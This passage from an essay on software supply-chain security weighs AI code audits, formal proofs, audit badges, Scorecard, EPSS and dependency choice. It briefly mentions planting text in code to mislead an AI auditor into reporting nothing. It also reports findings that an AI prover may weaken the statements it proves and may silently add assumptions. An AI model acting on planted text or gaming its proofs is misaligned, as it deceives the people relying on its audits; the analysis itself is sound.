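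Penalties would also work poorly for volunteer-run software. Regulators can fine a speaker company, but a volunteer threatened with a fine would stop maintaining the library, leaving everyone who depends on it worse off. The EU makes companies responsible for the free components in their products, which seems right because the companies earn money from those components and can afford to check them. But this doesn't protect people who install the library directly.

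Labels also last too long for software that changes often. Three years may suit a baby monitor, although its software changes too, but a library that publishes every two weeks would release 78 versions in that time, and any of them could be malicious. A certificate for axios as a project would have covered both the February fix and the malicious release in March. An audit of free software therefore needs to identify the exact version the auditor examined, as provenance does.

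## Could a badge report that AI has audited the code?

A badge could report an AI audit, but a user would learn very little from "AI audit: no findings". AI auditors miss some flaws, and a project could rerun an audit until it found nothing. A badge backed by a machine-checked proof would be much stronger, although it would cover only the property proved. To be useful, an ordinary audit badge would have to identify the exact code audited and show how good the auditor is at finding flaws.

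### What AI audits find

In an AI audit, a language model searches a project's code for vulnerabilities, usually with tools for running the code. Such audits now find flaws in software that experts have examined for years. Anthropic's model Claude found 493 security issues in 25 open-source projects, according to *Claude Finds 493 Security Issues in Open-Source Code* (Ticong, 2026). Some were protections that had stopped working without warning. Others led to fixes in OpenSSH, the program most administrators use to log in to remote servers.

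An audit can also be very cheap. A Hacker News commenter who audits the code of the chat program Zulip guessed that most projects would need only about $3 worth of tokens, the units in which AI companies charge, though he expected a huge project like Firefox to need much more care. Even if his guess is ten times too low, $30 is a small fraction of what a testing laboratory charges. Some maintainers pay nothing, because Anthropic now offers free scans of open-source projects (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*). The scanner uses several Claude models and sends maintainers reports with proposed fixes (Gooding, 2026, *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings*).

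Most of the cost is the time people spend checking the findings. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot by GitHub and Microsoft in which thousands of raw AI findings became 99 checked reports for six projects. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, fewer than one finding in 20 became a report. The others weren't necessarily wrong, since several findings can describe the same flaw.

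If the maintainer of the example library received 100 unfiltered findings, five of them real, and spent 15 minutes on each, she would need 25 hours, or five hours per real flaw. GitHub's security researchers check every report from their AI audits, according to *Too many instructions can hold back AI security audits* (Zorz, 2026). GitHub also plans to change its private reporting system to reduce the burden of low-quality reports, according to *Investing in the people shaping open source and securing the future together*.

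Reviewers were already short of time. In a survey supported by OpenSSF (2026), 58% of teams shipped code faster than they could review it for security. A badge that let reviewers skip some of this work would be popular even if it were unreliable.

### Recall and false alarms

A user who sees a clean report needs to know the auditor's recall, the share of existing flaws it finds. Some of the best published figures are for MDASH, a Microsoft system that uses several AI models to search for flaws and check each other's findings. The table combines results from InfoQ (2026) and the security company Threatcop.

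| Test of MDASH | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Past flaws in clfs.sys, a Windows component | Found 96% |
| Past flaws in tcpip.sys, another Windows component | Found 100% |
| Internal test with 21 flaws | Found all 21, with no false alarms |
| CyberGym, a public set of 1,507 flaws from 188 open-source projects | Scored 88.45%, and 96.55% less than three weeks later |

Recall on unknown flaws is probably lower than these results suggest. The Windows tests used known flaws, which are likely to be easier to find than ones everybody has missed. A model's training data may also have included descriptions of old flaws. CyberGym measures a different skill, because its standard form gives the system a description of each flaw and requires it to write an input that triggers the flaw.

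Logic bugs are a particular worry. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines them as cases where software breaks the unwritten rules for how it should work. For example, if a shop's website gives one customer another customer's discount, nothing crashes, so an automated tool has no obvious sign of the error.

The researchers tried four ways of using language models to find such bugs, and the simplest worked best. The title of Zorz's article about GitHub's audits makes a similar point about instructions. An elaborate audit is not necessarily a good one, so a badge that listed only the hours or the number of AI agents involved could impress users without showing that the audit was good.

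### What a clean report means

Suppose that projects like the example library have four serious flaws on average. If flaws occur independently, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance that a project has none is e raised to the power of minus the average, which is 1.8% for an average of four.

Suppose an auditor with a recall of 0.6 examines the library, and the maintainer fixes everything it finds. The auditor misses 40% of the flaws, so an average of 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 remain. The chance that none remain is e^(-1.6), or about 20%, so about four out of five libraries audited and fixed this way would still have a serious flaw.

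| Recall | Average number of flaws left | Chance that none are left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 2.8 | 6% |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 67% |
| 0.99 | 0.04 | 96% |

Under these assumptions, the chance is the same whether the auditor found nothing or found five flaws that the maintainer then fixed. If we know the average and the recall, the number of flaws an auditor finds is independent of the number it misses. So a badge that rewarded only empty reports would be unfair to maintainers who fix the flaws an audit finds.

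In practice we know neither number exactly, and an empty report is evidence about both. It suggests that the project has fewer flaws than average, but also that the audit was poor. Suppose the auditor's recall is 0.9 for half of all projects, perhaps those in common programming languages, and 0.3 for the other half. Its average recall is still 0.6. It returns an empty report for 2.7% of the projects it handles well and 30% of those it handles badly, so about 92% of its empty reports come from projects where it misses most flaws. A project with an empty report then has an 11% chance of having no serious flaws, compared with 20% if recall were 0.6 for every project.

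Blind spots also limit what repeated audits can achieve. The next table compares two auditors with an average recall of 0.6. One is equally likely to find each of the four flaws on any attempt. The other finds, on average, 80% of the three flaws that cause crashes but never finds the fourth, a logic bug.

| Number of audits | Chance that no flaws are left, without blind spots | Chance that no flaws are left, with a blind spot |
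| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 53% | 33% |
| 3 | 77% | 36% |
| 5 | 96% | 37% |

The auditor with the blind spot can never exceed 37%. Running the same model again mostly repeats its blind spots, and running a different model trained on similar data might too.

All these figures also assume that the fixes work. In the podcast episode *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* (Bressers, 2026), Hoodlet discusses a study he co-wrote on the success rate of AI-written fixes. If half the fixes in the example failed, 1.2 of the 2.4 flaws the auditor found would remain, along with the 1.6 it missed. The chance that the library has no serious flaws would then be 6%, the same as if every fix worked but the auditor had found only 30% of the flaws.

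### Turning tests into proofs

Formal verification avoids the recall problem for the properties it covers. Someone writes down precisely what a program must do, then proves mathematically that it does this for every permitted input. This used to take experts years even for small programs. A well-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system, with about 8,700 lines of code.

In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced security proofs for 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic worked with Theorem, a company that specialises in formal verification. The method, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes it, had three main steps:

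1. The researchers started with the libraries' existing fuzz tests, small programs that feed random input to a library and watch for crashes. The tests came from OSS-Fuzz, a free Google service that runs them for open-source projects.
2. They turned each test into a mathematical statement about the compiled program, that for any input under 64 MB it finishes normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.
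3. Claude wrote a proof of the statement, and the core of a proof checker called Rocq checked every step.

A fuzzer can try billions of inputs, but there are about 10 to the power of 241 possible inputs that are 100 bytes long. The proofs cover all of them, as well as longer inputs up to the limit. They also exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). One was a vulnerability in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. When a bug made a statement false, Claude had to patch the code before the statement could be proved.

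The project took a few weeks and covered 239 tests. Claude wrote 180 million lines of proofs in total (Smith, 2026). In one example from OpenNET, a program of 18,000 processor instructions had about 600,000 lines of proof, or around 33 lines per instruction. Nobody is going to read a proof that long, but nobody needs to, because a proof checker can check it.

This makes a proof a much better basis for a badge than an empty report. An empty report only shows that the auditor found nothing, and its value depends on what share of bugs the auditor catches, which users don't know. Anyone with the files can check a proof without trusting the person or AI that wrote it. In *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025), the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann argues that it doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense, because the checker will reject it.

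Retrying a proof is also harmless. If Claude writes a valid proof after a thousand failures, that proof is just as good as one written on the first attempt, whereas a clean audit on the thousandth attempt is worthless. A proof doesn't go out of date when a better model appears, though it no longer applies once the code changes.

### What a proof leaves out

A no-crash proof covers only crashes and similar failures. It can rule out flaws like the axios vulnerability from February, which let an attacker crash a program. But a website that gives customers each other's discounts could still have a perfect proof. In the example with the blind spot, a proof that ruled out all three crash flaws would leave one logic bug on average and a 37% chance of no serious flaws, which is as good as any number of those audits could achieve. Adding an audit that found 60% of logic bugs would raise that chance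 to 67%, so the two badges would work well together.

The proofs also apply only to the functions that the 239 tests exercise, and to a mathematical model of a computer. The model doesn't include programs that do several things at once, libraries that a program loads while running, or faulty hardware. It describes RISC-V processors, while most servers and PCs use x86. This gap is closing. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a machine-checked proof that covers the entire run of an x86 program under Linux. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code system also proves properties of compiled code, according to TWiT's *What Is Formal Code Verification and Why Does it Matter* (2026).

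Software can still have flaws outside what a proof covers. The compression program lean-zip has a proof that compressing and then decompressing any file under 1 GB returns the original. kirancodes.me describes how a Claude agent ran lean-zip 105 million times over a weekend to look for bugs. The agent found no memory errors in the application's own code, but it did find two bugs, one of them in the software that lean-zip needs in order to run. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (jmason.ie, 2026) points out that both bugs were outside what the proofs covered.

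The property may also be the wrong one. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for the verification company Runtime Verification, give an example in *The proof is in the spec*. Researchers gave an AI tool a deliberately false claim, that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the right answer is 45). When the tool translated the claim into formal mathematics, it added the assumption that x was a whole number, without flagging it. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the false claim became provable.

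Another agent that Tolmach and Klaus mention produced formal statements that passed the checker's basic tests 89.5% of the time, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. AI reviewers don't fully solve this, since they missed a quarter of the failures in a study of AI-written program specifications.

Anthropic's approach is less exposed to this problem than most, because people had already written the tests that define the properties, and the proofs are about the compiled program, not an AI's rewrite of it. Another safeguard is to let people decide what counts as correct. In *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST*, Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to prove properties of part of the library behind xz. The agents worked on the proofs over 1,595 sessions, but people kept control of the statements to be proved.

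A proof about source code doesn't replace provenance. The person who attacked xz in 2024 hid the backdoor in test files and the build script, so a proof about the decompression code would still have been valid.

People mean many different things by "formally verified", as Keles (2026) writes in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, so those two words would make a poor badge. A good badge would state the property proved, the exact file, the limits on the input and the type of computer, and would show how much of the project the proofs cover. Andrews and Zhang (2026) report coverage in *Formalizing CPython*, a project in which AI agents are writing proofs about the program that runs almost all Python code. So far 4,071 functions, or 16% of the program, have passed review by a second agent. Separate figures for each part range from 9% of the standard library to 100% of the grammar rules.

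### What an audit attestation should contain

Most projects won't have proofs for a while, and proofs won't cover everything, so ordinary audits will still matter. An audit attestation could use the same signing system as provenance. The table shows what the attestation might contain for an invented version 2.4.1 of the example library.

| Field | Example | Why users need it |
| --- | --- | --- |
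| Exact code | Hash of the package for version 2.4.1 | The next version may be completely different |
| Model and tools | Name and version of the model, its instructions, and the programs it could run | Recall varies a lot between models |
| Scope | All source files, but no dependencies | Flaws may be in the part that nobody checked |
| Effort | Three runs, $9 in total | A brief look finds less than a long one |
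| Findings | Two serious, five minor | Shows how much the auditor found before any fixes |
| Resolution | Both serious flaws fixed in 2.4.2, one minor finding disputed | Finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone |
| Date | 1 December 2026 | Newer models may find more |
| Who ran it | Name of the auditor, and who chose and paid them | An auditor may want to please the customer |
| Measured recall | Found 12 of 20 planted flaws | Without it, a clean report is almost impossible to interpret |

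The exact code has to mean the released package, because it can differ from the code in the repository. In *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, Bressers (2026) interviews a researcher who looks for security fixes that are on a project's main branch but missing from a released version. An auditor who examined only the main branch of such a project would miss a vulnerability that remains in the released version.

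It matters just as much to record whether the audit's findings were fixed. PHP, the programming language behind most websites, had a security audit in 2024, funded by the German government. According to OpenSSF's *The PHP Security Wake-Up Call* (2026), follow-up work showed early signs of the problem behind a critical vulnerability. The project released the fix on 21 October 2026. The PHP Foundation, which pays some of the language's developers, attributes the delay partly to a lack of resources and partly to weak decision-making. During that delay, a badge reading "audited in 2024" would have been accurate even though the problem had not been fixed.

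Fixing a flaw also changes the code. In the table, the auditor examined version 2.4.1, but users will install 2.4.2, which nobody has audited. Either the auditor must examine the new version or a second attestation must cover the changes. Given the doubts about AI-written fixes, that attestation should include a test that triggers the original flaw and shows that the fix stops it.

### Existing formats

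No widely used format has all of these fields, but several have some of them. SLSA provenance uses a general format called in-toto, in which a signed statement links a claim to the hash of a file. Anyone can define a new type of claim, so someone could define one for AI audits. An existing type for vulnerability scans records the scanner, its version, the results and when the scan ran. But it's for tools that look up known vulnerabilities, and it has no fields for effort or for what happened to each finding.

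Mozilla's cargo-vet tool lets people record that they have reviewed a particular version of a Rust package and that it meets a standard such as "safe to deploy". A reviewer can also vouch for only the changes between two versions, which would suit a library that publishes every two weeks. Other companies can import these reviews. But the format is designed to record a trusted person's judgement, and doesn't require a list of findings.

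Suppliers can use a format called VEX to state whether a known vulnerability affects their product and whether they have fixed it. SLSA's verification summary could then combine all the evidence into a single result, if a trusted organisation applied a sensible policy.

None of these formats has a standard field for measured recall. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), which covers the company's own search for flaws in open-source software, comes closer. It separates "candidates", meaning everything Claude suspected, from findings that outside security firms have reviewed, and defines a true positive rate for the reviewed findings. That rate shows how often Claude's reports are right, but not how many flaws Claude misses. It also covers the whole programme, so a user couldn't apply it to one library.

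OpenSSF would be an obvious body to define a common format, since it already runs Scorecard and the Best Practices Badge. In October, OpenSSF (2026) published a guide to finding and fixing vulnerabilities with AI. Its Gemara project is also trying to settle the meaning of terms like "attestation".

### How to game an audit

The easiest way to game this badge is to repeat the audit and publish only the clean result. Suppose the example library has exactly four serious flaws and the maintainer doesn't want to fix them. The table shows how many runs she would need for an even chance of at least one clean report, and what they would cost at $3 a run.

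| Auditor's recall | Chance that one run misses all four flaws | Runs for an even chance of a clean report | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 24% | 3 | $9 |
| 0.6 | 2.6% | 27 | $81 |
| 0.9 | 0.01% | About 6,900 | About $21,000 |

Repeating an audit until the code passes costs almost nothing with a weak auditor, such as an old and cheap model, but with a strong auditor it costs more than fixing the flaws. The real cost is probably higher for every auditor, because the model will find some obvious flaws every time. Someone gaming the audit would have to fix those and could leave only the hard ones, which would at least make the library a little safer.

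A maintainer can get an empty report even more easily by narrowing the audit's scope. For a typical project, with four serious flaws on average, an auditor that finds 60% of flaws returns an empty report 9% of the time. If the maintainer asks it to examine only a tenth of the code, and the flaws are evenly spread, that rises to 79%. The maintainer could raise the chance further by choosing the tenth that does the least. Someone could also put text in the code to mislead the model into reporting nothing.

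Proofs can be gamed in a similar way. Nobody can fake the proof, but anyone can choose an easy property to prove, such as that the program never crashes when the input is empty. This can happen even when the maintainer is honest. Tolmach and Klaus warn that an AI agent has an incentive to weaken the statement it is proving if its developers reward it for completing proofs.

### Countermeasures

Planting flaws in the code is the best guard against weak auditors and narrow scopes. If an independent organisation spread 20 flaws across a private copy of the code, a weak auditor would miss most of them, and an auditor who looked at only a tenth of the code would find about two at most.

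The measurement is fairly rough. If the auditor finds 12 of 20 planted flaws, its estimated recall is 0.6, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.39 to 0.78. For a project with four serious flaws on average, the chance that none are left after the audit is then between 9% and 42%. If the auditor found 60 of 100 planted flaws, the range would narrow to between 14% and 29%. An AI could write 100 flaws cheaply, but they might be the sort that AI auditors find easily. Reversing old fixes would give more realistic flaws, but an auditor might find them only because the originals were in its training data.

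Registering audits in advance would reveal repeated attempts. The auditor would post the model, the scope and a hash of the code in a public log before starting, and the result afterwards. An entry with no result would be grounds for suspicion. The maintainer could still run 27 private audits first, but they would improve her chances in the registered one only if she fixed what they found, which would make the code safer. The log would have to group entries by project, because otherwise she could change one character and register the library again as new code.

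It would help even more if somebody else chose the auditor. This is easier with AI than with accounting firms, since anyone can rerun an AI audit. A company that depends on the library could repeat the audit with its own model for a few dollars and ignore the badge. The tools are available. According to Microsoft, all seven finalists in the AI Cyber Challenge, a US government contest to build systems that find and fix vulnerabilities, made their systems open source. Using a different model also reduces the blind-spot problem, though probably by less than the number of available models suggests.

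Auditors could also publish the assumptions they tested, along with any flaws they found. Imperial College London's *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* describes a method in which a language model has to write down its assumptions about the code, and a fuzzer then tries to break them. An auditor who found no flaws could still publish a list of assumptions that had survived testing. This is weaker than a proof, but other people could rerun the tests and see what the auditor hadn't considered.

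Finally, audit badges should expire. An audit of one version shouldn't count for the next, and at $3 an audit, a library with 26 releases a year could audit them all for $78. A badge should also lose value as better models appear. MDASH's score on CyberGym rose from 88.45% to 96.55% in under three weeks, which cut the share of flaws it missed by more than two thirds. Repeating every audit whenever a company releases a model would be tedious for maintainers, though. It would be simpler to record the model and the date on the badge, and let each user's software apply its own age limit.

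### Does publishing findings help attackers?

If an attestation lists "two serious flaws, not yet fixed", attackers learn that the project has flaws to find, and if it names the files, they learn where to look. But attackers can also run their own audits. The Zulip auditor advises maintainers to assume that attackers have already done so, and at $3 a project this seems a safe assumption for any popular library. Keeping a flaw secret gives less protection if anyone can rediscover it in an afternoon. Secrecy still has some value when the auditor used a better model than attackers can get, or put in far more effort than they would.

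The usual compromise is to tell the maintainers first. Anthropic notifies a project privately once it has validated a finding, and allows time for a fix before publishing the details. An attestation could follow the same schedule. The auditor would publish a hash of the full report immediately and the report itself after the deadline. Users could then use the hash to detect any change made to the report in between.

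The delay would have to be the same for every project. If clean reports appeared immediately and others after 90 days, attackers could tell which projects had flaws by seeing which badges were late. With a fixed delay, users would have to wait 90 days even for a clean report, and by then a library that releases every two weeks would be about six versions ahead. For projects that release often, the auditor may have to publish only the result for the repaired version at first, and reveal the earlier findings once most users have updated.

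The deadline should also depend on when users can install the fix, not on when it reaches the repository. A fix on the main branch is public, so attackers can read it and work out the flaw before users have an update. Bressers notes that unreleased fixes used to be very hard to find and are now very easy to find.

Proofs raise a similar problem. Anthropic is publishing the proofs for programs that needed no changes, presumably because a proof for a patched program would help attackers find the bug in the unpatched one. It is also publishing the statements that Claude couldn't prove. These could give attackers a few ideas, but a failed proof may only mean the proof was too difficult, and other researchers need the statements to finish the proofs.

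## How much should a badge change your view of a dependency?

A badge should change a user's view of a project only as far as it separates projects that run into trouble from projects that don't. A bad result can be strong evidence of risk if it is rare, but it is weak evidence if most projects share it. The xz backdoor shows how easy it is to confuse common bad results with rare ones.

### What Scorecard showed for xz

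At the end of March 2024, the engineer Andres Freund announced that xz, the Linux compression tool, contained a backdoor, which he had found by accident while measuring PostgreSQL's performance. That evening a blogger ran Scorecard on the project. According to jvt.me's *What can we learn about the backdooring of xz/liblzma*, it scored 0 on Code-Review, because 29 of the last 30 changes had no review, and 0 on Branch-Protection. The blogger considered both scores a useful indication of the project's health. They fitted the explanation people were giving on GitHub, that one developer could push changes alone.

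But someone checking a month earlier would have found the same zeros in most other projects, so the scores would not have singled out xz. In the 2025 npm study, 74.6% of repositories scored 0 on Code-Review and 85.9% scored 0 on Branch-Protection. An average npm package brings in 79 others, and about 59 of those would score 0 on Code-Review if they were typical of the study.

The attacker's activity could also have made xz look better on other checks. The Maintained check counts commits no matter who makes them, so the attacker's own work counted towards it. The Fuzzing check gives credit for using Google's OSS-Fuzz service, which xz did, but in March 2023 xz's main contact address for that service changed to the attacker's. Durieux (2025) describes the attack as a manipulation of normal engineering practices to gain legitimacy.

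### The most that a zero can tell you

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, puts a limit on how much any warning sign can matter:

chance of trouble, given the sign = chance of trouble before × (share of troubled projects with the sign ÷ share of all projects with the sign)

Suppose that attackers compromise one library in 1,000 each year. Code-Review would work best as a warning if every compromised library scored 0. The first share would then be 1 and the second 0.746, so a score of 0 would multiply the risk by 1/0.746, or 1.34, raising the yearly chance of compromise from 1 in 1,000 to 1.34 in 1,000. If only 80% of the compromised libraries scored 0, the factor would be 1.07.

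Seeing both zeros doesn't help much more than seeing one. Between 60.5% and 74.6% of the npm repositories must have scored 0 on both checks, depending on how much the groups that scored 0 on each check overlap. So the two zeros together can multiply the risk by at most 1.65, and possibly by no more than 1.34.

Xz is an older C program, not an npm package, and reaches most users through Linux distributions, so its real factor could be different. The npm study doesn't measure how often such projects score 0. If only 40% did, a zero could multiply the risk by up to 2.5. But many of these projects review changes on mailing lists, where Scorecard doesn't detect the reviews, so a zero is less informative for them.

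A good result on the same check could matter more than a bad one because it is rarer. If 90% of compromised libraries had scored 0, a zero would multiply the risk by 1.21, while any other result would multiply it by 0.1/0.254, or 0.39. That would be a real reassurance, but nobody has shown that the 90% assumption is true, and the npm study's results for Code-Review and open vulnerabilities point the other way.

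### Rare warning signs

The table applies the same calculation to other signs. The last column gives an upper limit, which a sign reaches only if every troubled project shows it.

| Sign | Share of packages or repositories with it | Most it can multiply the risk by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No attestation | 93.4% to 98.0% | 1.07 |
| Maintained score of 0 | 86.7% | 1.15 |
| Branch-Protection score of 0 | 85.9% | 1.16 |
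| Code-Review score of 0 | 74.6% | 1.34 |
| A script that runs during installation | 2.2% | 45 |

*Reproducibility is Not Enough* (2026) found that only 2.0% to 6.6% of packages had an attestation, depending on the registry. *Software Supply Chain Smells* (2026) lists both missing provenance and invalid signatures as warnings. Nearly every package lacks provenance, but invalid signatures should be much rarer, so they deserve far more attention.

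Installation scripts stand out because most packages don't need them. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026) explains that they run with the user's full privileges before she has used the package. *What are Weak Links in the npm Supply Chain?* (2021) searched these scripts for keywords typical of known malicious packages, such as commands that download files. Of the 74 packages that matched, 11 (about 15%) were malicious. If one npm package in 1,000 is malicious, a match makes a package about 150 times as likely to be malicious.

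Even so, 63 of the 74 were harmless, so a match justifies reading the script but not rejecting the package. The 2.2% figure is also several years old. Attackers can avoid the sign, as the GHAPPIER attacker did, and npm 12's new default gives them a good reason to.

Losing provenance, as axios did with the malicious release 1.14.1, is a much stronger warning sign than never having had it. If one genuine release in 200 lost its provenance (an invented figure), the loss could multiply the risk that a release is malicious by up to 200.

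A tool has to compare releases from the same line, though. Axios published its older 0.x line with a stored token, so a tool that compared each release with the latest from any line would raise a false alarm at every genuine 0.x update. pnpm, an alternative to npm's own installer, has a "no-downgrade" rule. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026), a study of release evidence, cites a 2025 request that the rule compare only releases with the same major version (the first number).

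### A score that events can prove wrong

Researchers can measure how much a score from the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) should change your view of a dependency, because they can compare its forecasts with what attackers later do. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, runs EPSS. For each published vulnerability (CVE), it gives a daily estimate of the probability that attackers will exploit the flaw within the next 30 days. According to *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025), the inputs include the supplier, the age of the flaw, mentions of it online and whether anyone has published code that exploits it. FIRST publishes the scores but not the model or its data.

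Version 5, the current version, came out on 15 June 2026 and covers more than 318,000 CVEs. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that version 5 scored 0.633 on a test of how well it ranks exploited flaws above the others, compared with 0.514 for version 4 on the same data. A perfect model would score 1 and random guessing about 0.025. Empirical Security helped build EPSS, so these are the makers' own figures.

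In *Ties at the Top*, an outside test of version 4, Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) imagined a team that can look into only 5% of new CVEs. They ranked the CVEs by the scores available 30 days after publication, leaving out any that CISA already listed as exploited. They then counted how many CVEs in the top 5% were added to CISA's list over the next 180 days. For comparison, they also ranked the CVEs by CVSS score, which rates severity from 0 to 10 (the axios flaw scored 7.5).

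| | CVEs from mid-March to December 2025 | CVEs from January to March 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CVEs ranked | 38,368 | 15,141 |
| CVEs selected | 1,919 | 758 |
| Later added to CISA's list | 40 | 11 |
| Of these, selected by EPSS | 16 | 3 |
| Selected by severity | 5 | 4 |
| Expected from a random choice | 2 | 0.6 |

In the 2025 group, being in the top 5% of EPSS scores multiplied the chance of a later listing by eight. This factor was measured, unlike the ceilings in the earlier table. The 2026 result is much less clear because it rests on 11 events and could have gone the other way. Severity scores have only one decimal place, so 1,434 CVEs tied at 9.8 for the last 589 places. Depending on how that tie was broken, severity could have had from one to five hits.

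EPSS still missed 24 of the 40 flaws in the 2025 group, and severity and EPSS together missed 21. CISA's list is also an imperfect measure because it omits some flaws that attackers use.

A good forecast also changes as new evidence arrives. For CVE-2025-68613, a flaw published in December 2025, EPSS put the chance of exploitation at 3.5% a week after publication and 63.8% after 30 days. CISA added the flaw to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities in March. Scorecard has no comparable way to respond to signs that attackers have become interested in a project.

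### Why whole projects have no equivalent

EPSS works because it predicts one narrow outcome, whether attackers will exploit a given CVE within 30 days, and because enough CVEs have been exploited to train a model. Project security is harder to predict because it covers many outcomes, including a vulnerability, a slow fix, a malicious release or a maintainer who quits, and a score that predicted one of these might be useless for the others.

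The records are also poor. Attacks on established projects are rare. Vulnerability counts depend on how hard people have looked, so researchers can't tell which projects to count as trouble-free.

Malicious packages are easier to count. Zahan and Williams cite 704,102 identified since 2019. Researchers could test a score against them, but a model trained on packages that were malicious from the start would mostly learn to recognise new fakes. Such a model wouldn't help with axios or xz, which had been legitimate for years.

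The recent paper *Forecasting the Maintained Score from the OpenSSF Scorecard* used three years of history from 3,220 repositories behind important Python packages to predict their Maintained scores up to six months ahead. Its predictions of whether a score would be low, moderate or high were more than 95% accurate. Such forecasts could warn a user that a project is likely to become inactive, but they predict only the score and don't show whether inactive projects come to harm.

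### The Dependency Confidence Index

Newer proposals mostly combine more signals into another total score. In *DCI*, Albrecht and Reitmann (2026) present the Dependency Confidence Index, which combines nine factors into a score from 0 to 1 for each library. They derived the weights by asking ten software developers to compare the factors in pairs. Security got the highest weight (0.277), followed by code quality (0.164) and project health (0.140).

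The researchers ran the index on 100 of the most depended-on Python packages, and it worked for 92. Every package got full marks for security, so the factor that developers considered most important did not distinguish them. Whether a package used a dependency management tool made the most difference. This yes-or-no question is worth 0.096 points, more than the standard deviation of the total scores (0.087).

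The index also scored missing data as if it were a bad result. The software couldn't measure how much of each project's code its tests covered, so it recorded 0 for every package. This didn't change the ranking because every package's score fell by the same amount, but it would if the measurement worked for some packages and failed for others.

Albrecht and Reitmann had no record of which packages were trustworthy, so they checked the index by comparing it with Scorecard. The correlation was 0.396, so the two scores share about 16% of their variation. It fell to 0.228 without the measurements they have in common. Even a perfect match would have shown only that the index repeats Scorecard, whose own link to security is in doubt. The researchers acknowledge that the best test would be whether the index helps detect real attacks, which they leave to a larger study.

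The index charts each factor separately, which is more useful than the total. A developer choosing between libraries could see at once that one is badly documented and another has a single maintainer. She should ignore the total until someone has tested it against outcomes.

### Choosing between two libraries

Since no tested score exists for projects, a user has to combine the evidence herself. This procedure takes perhaps half an hour:

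1. **Decide which risk matters.** Accidental flaws, malicious releases and abandonment call for different evidence.
2. **Read the individual checks before the total.** Scorecard's structured results make this easier. Give little weight to a bad result that most projects share.
3. **Treat missing data as unknown.** An inconclusive check is neither a pass nor a fail, and neither is an absence of CVEs.
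4. **Check provenance against the source you expect.** Find the repository through the project's own website or an older release. Look for changes from earlier releases too.
5. **Consider how exposed the code will be.** Ask who can send it data, and what an attacker who controlled it could reach.

The last step can matter more than all the others. Even the xz backdoor threatened only some users, because it went only into certain Linux packages for one common type of processor (Arasaratnam, Pursell and colleagues, 2024, *xz Backdoor CVE-2024-3094*).

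Suppose the developer building the shop's website needs to read suppliers' spreadsheets, and the example library does this. A rival library, also invented, comes from a team of three who reviewed every change and published through a workflow, but stopped work 14 months ago.

| | Example library | Rival |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aggregate score | 3.6 | 6.1 |
| Maintained | 10 | 0 |
| Code-Review | 0 | 10 |
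| Branch-Protection | 0 | 8 |
| Known, unfixed vulnerabilities | None | Two |
| Dangerous-Workflow | Inconclusive | 10 |
| Provenance | Never had any | Valid, from the expected repository |

The rival's 6.1 also includes full marks for Binary-Artifacts, Token-Permissions, Packaging, Security-Policy, CI-Tests and License. Signed-Releases is inconclusive, and the remaining checks score 0.

First, suppose that anyone can upload a spreadsheet to the shop's website. The main risk is a file designed to exploit a flaw, so the rival's two vulnerabilities matter a great deal. One lets a malicious spreadsheet crash the program, and EPSS gives it a 0.2% chance of exploitation in the next 30 days. The other lets a spreadsheet read private files on the server, and has a 4% chance. At that rate, the chance over a year would be about 39%. EPSS counts exploitation anywhere in the world, so the risk to one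 small shop is lower, but nobody is working on a fix.

The example library is the better choice, despite its lower score. Its zeros on Code-Review and Branch-Protection are too common to matter much. Its clean record may only mean that nobody has looked for flaws, so she could run an AI audit for a few dollars. She should also run the library in a separate process that can't reach customers' data, so that a flaw everyone has missed would do less damage.

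Now suppose she types the spreadsheets herself and reads them on an office computer that also stores the shop's passwords. Nobody can send the library a hostile file, so the rival's two vulnerabilities are almost harmless. The main danger is a malicious release. The example library's maintainer publishes from her laptop, and anyone who took over that laptop could reach every user, as happened with axios. VentureBeat reports that the first infections in that attack came 89 seconds after the release, so installing new versions on the day they appear would be risky.

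The rival is the better choice for the office computer. She can check that the provenance names the team's repository and usual workflow, then record the exact version and its hash in a lockfile, which should keep the version the same until she decides to update. If a new version appeared after 14 months of inactivity, particularly from a new maintainer, she should read the changes before installing it.
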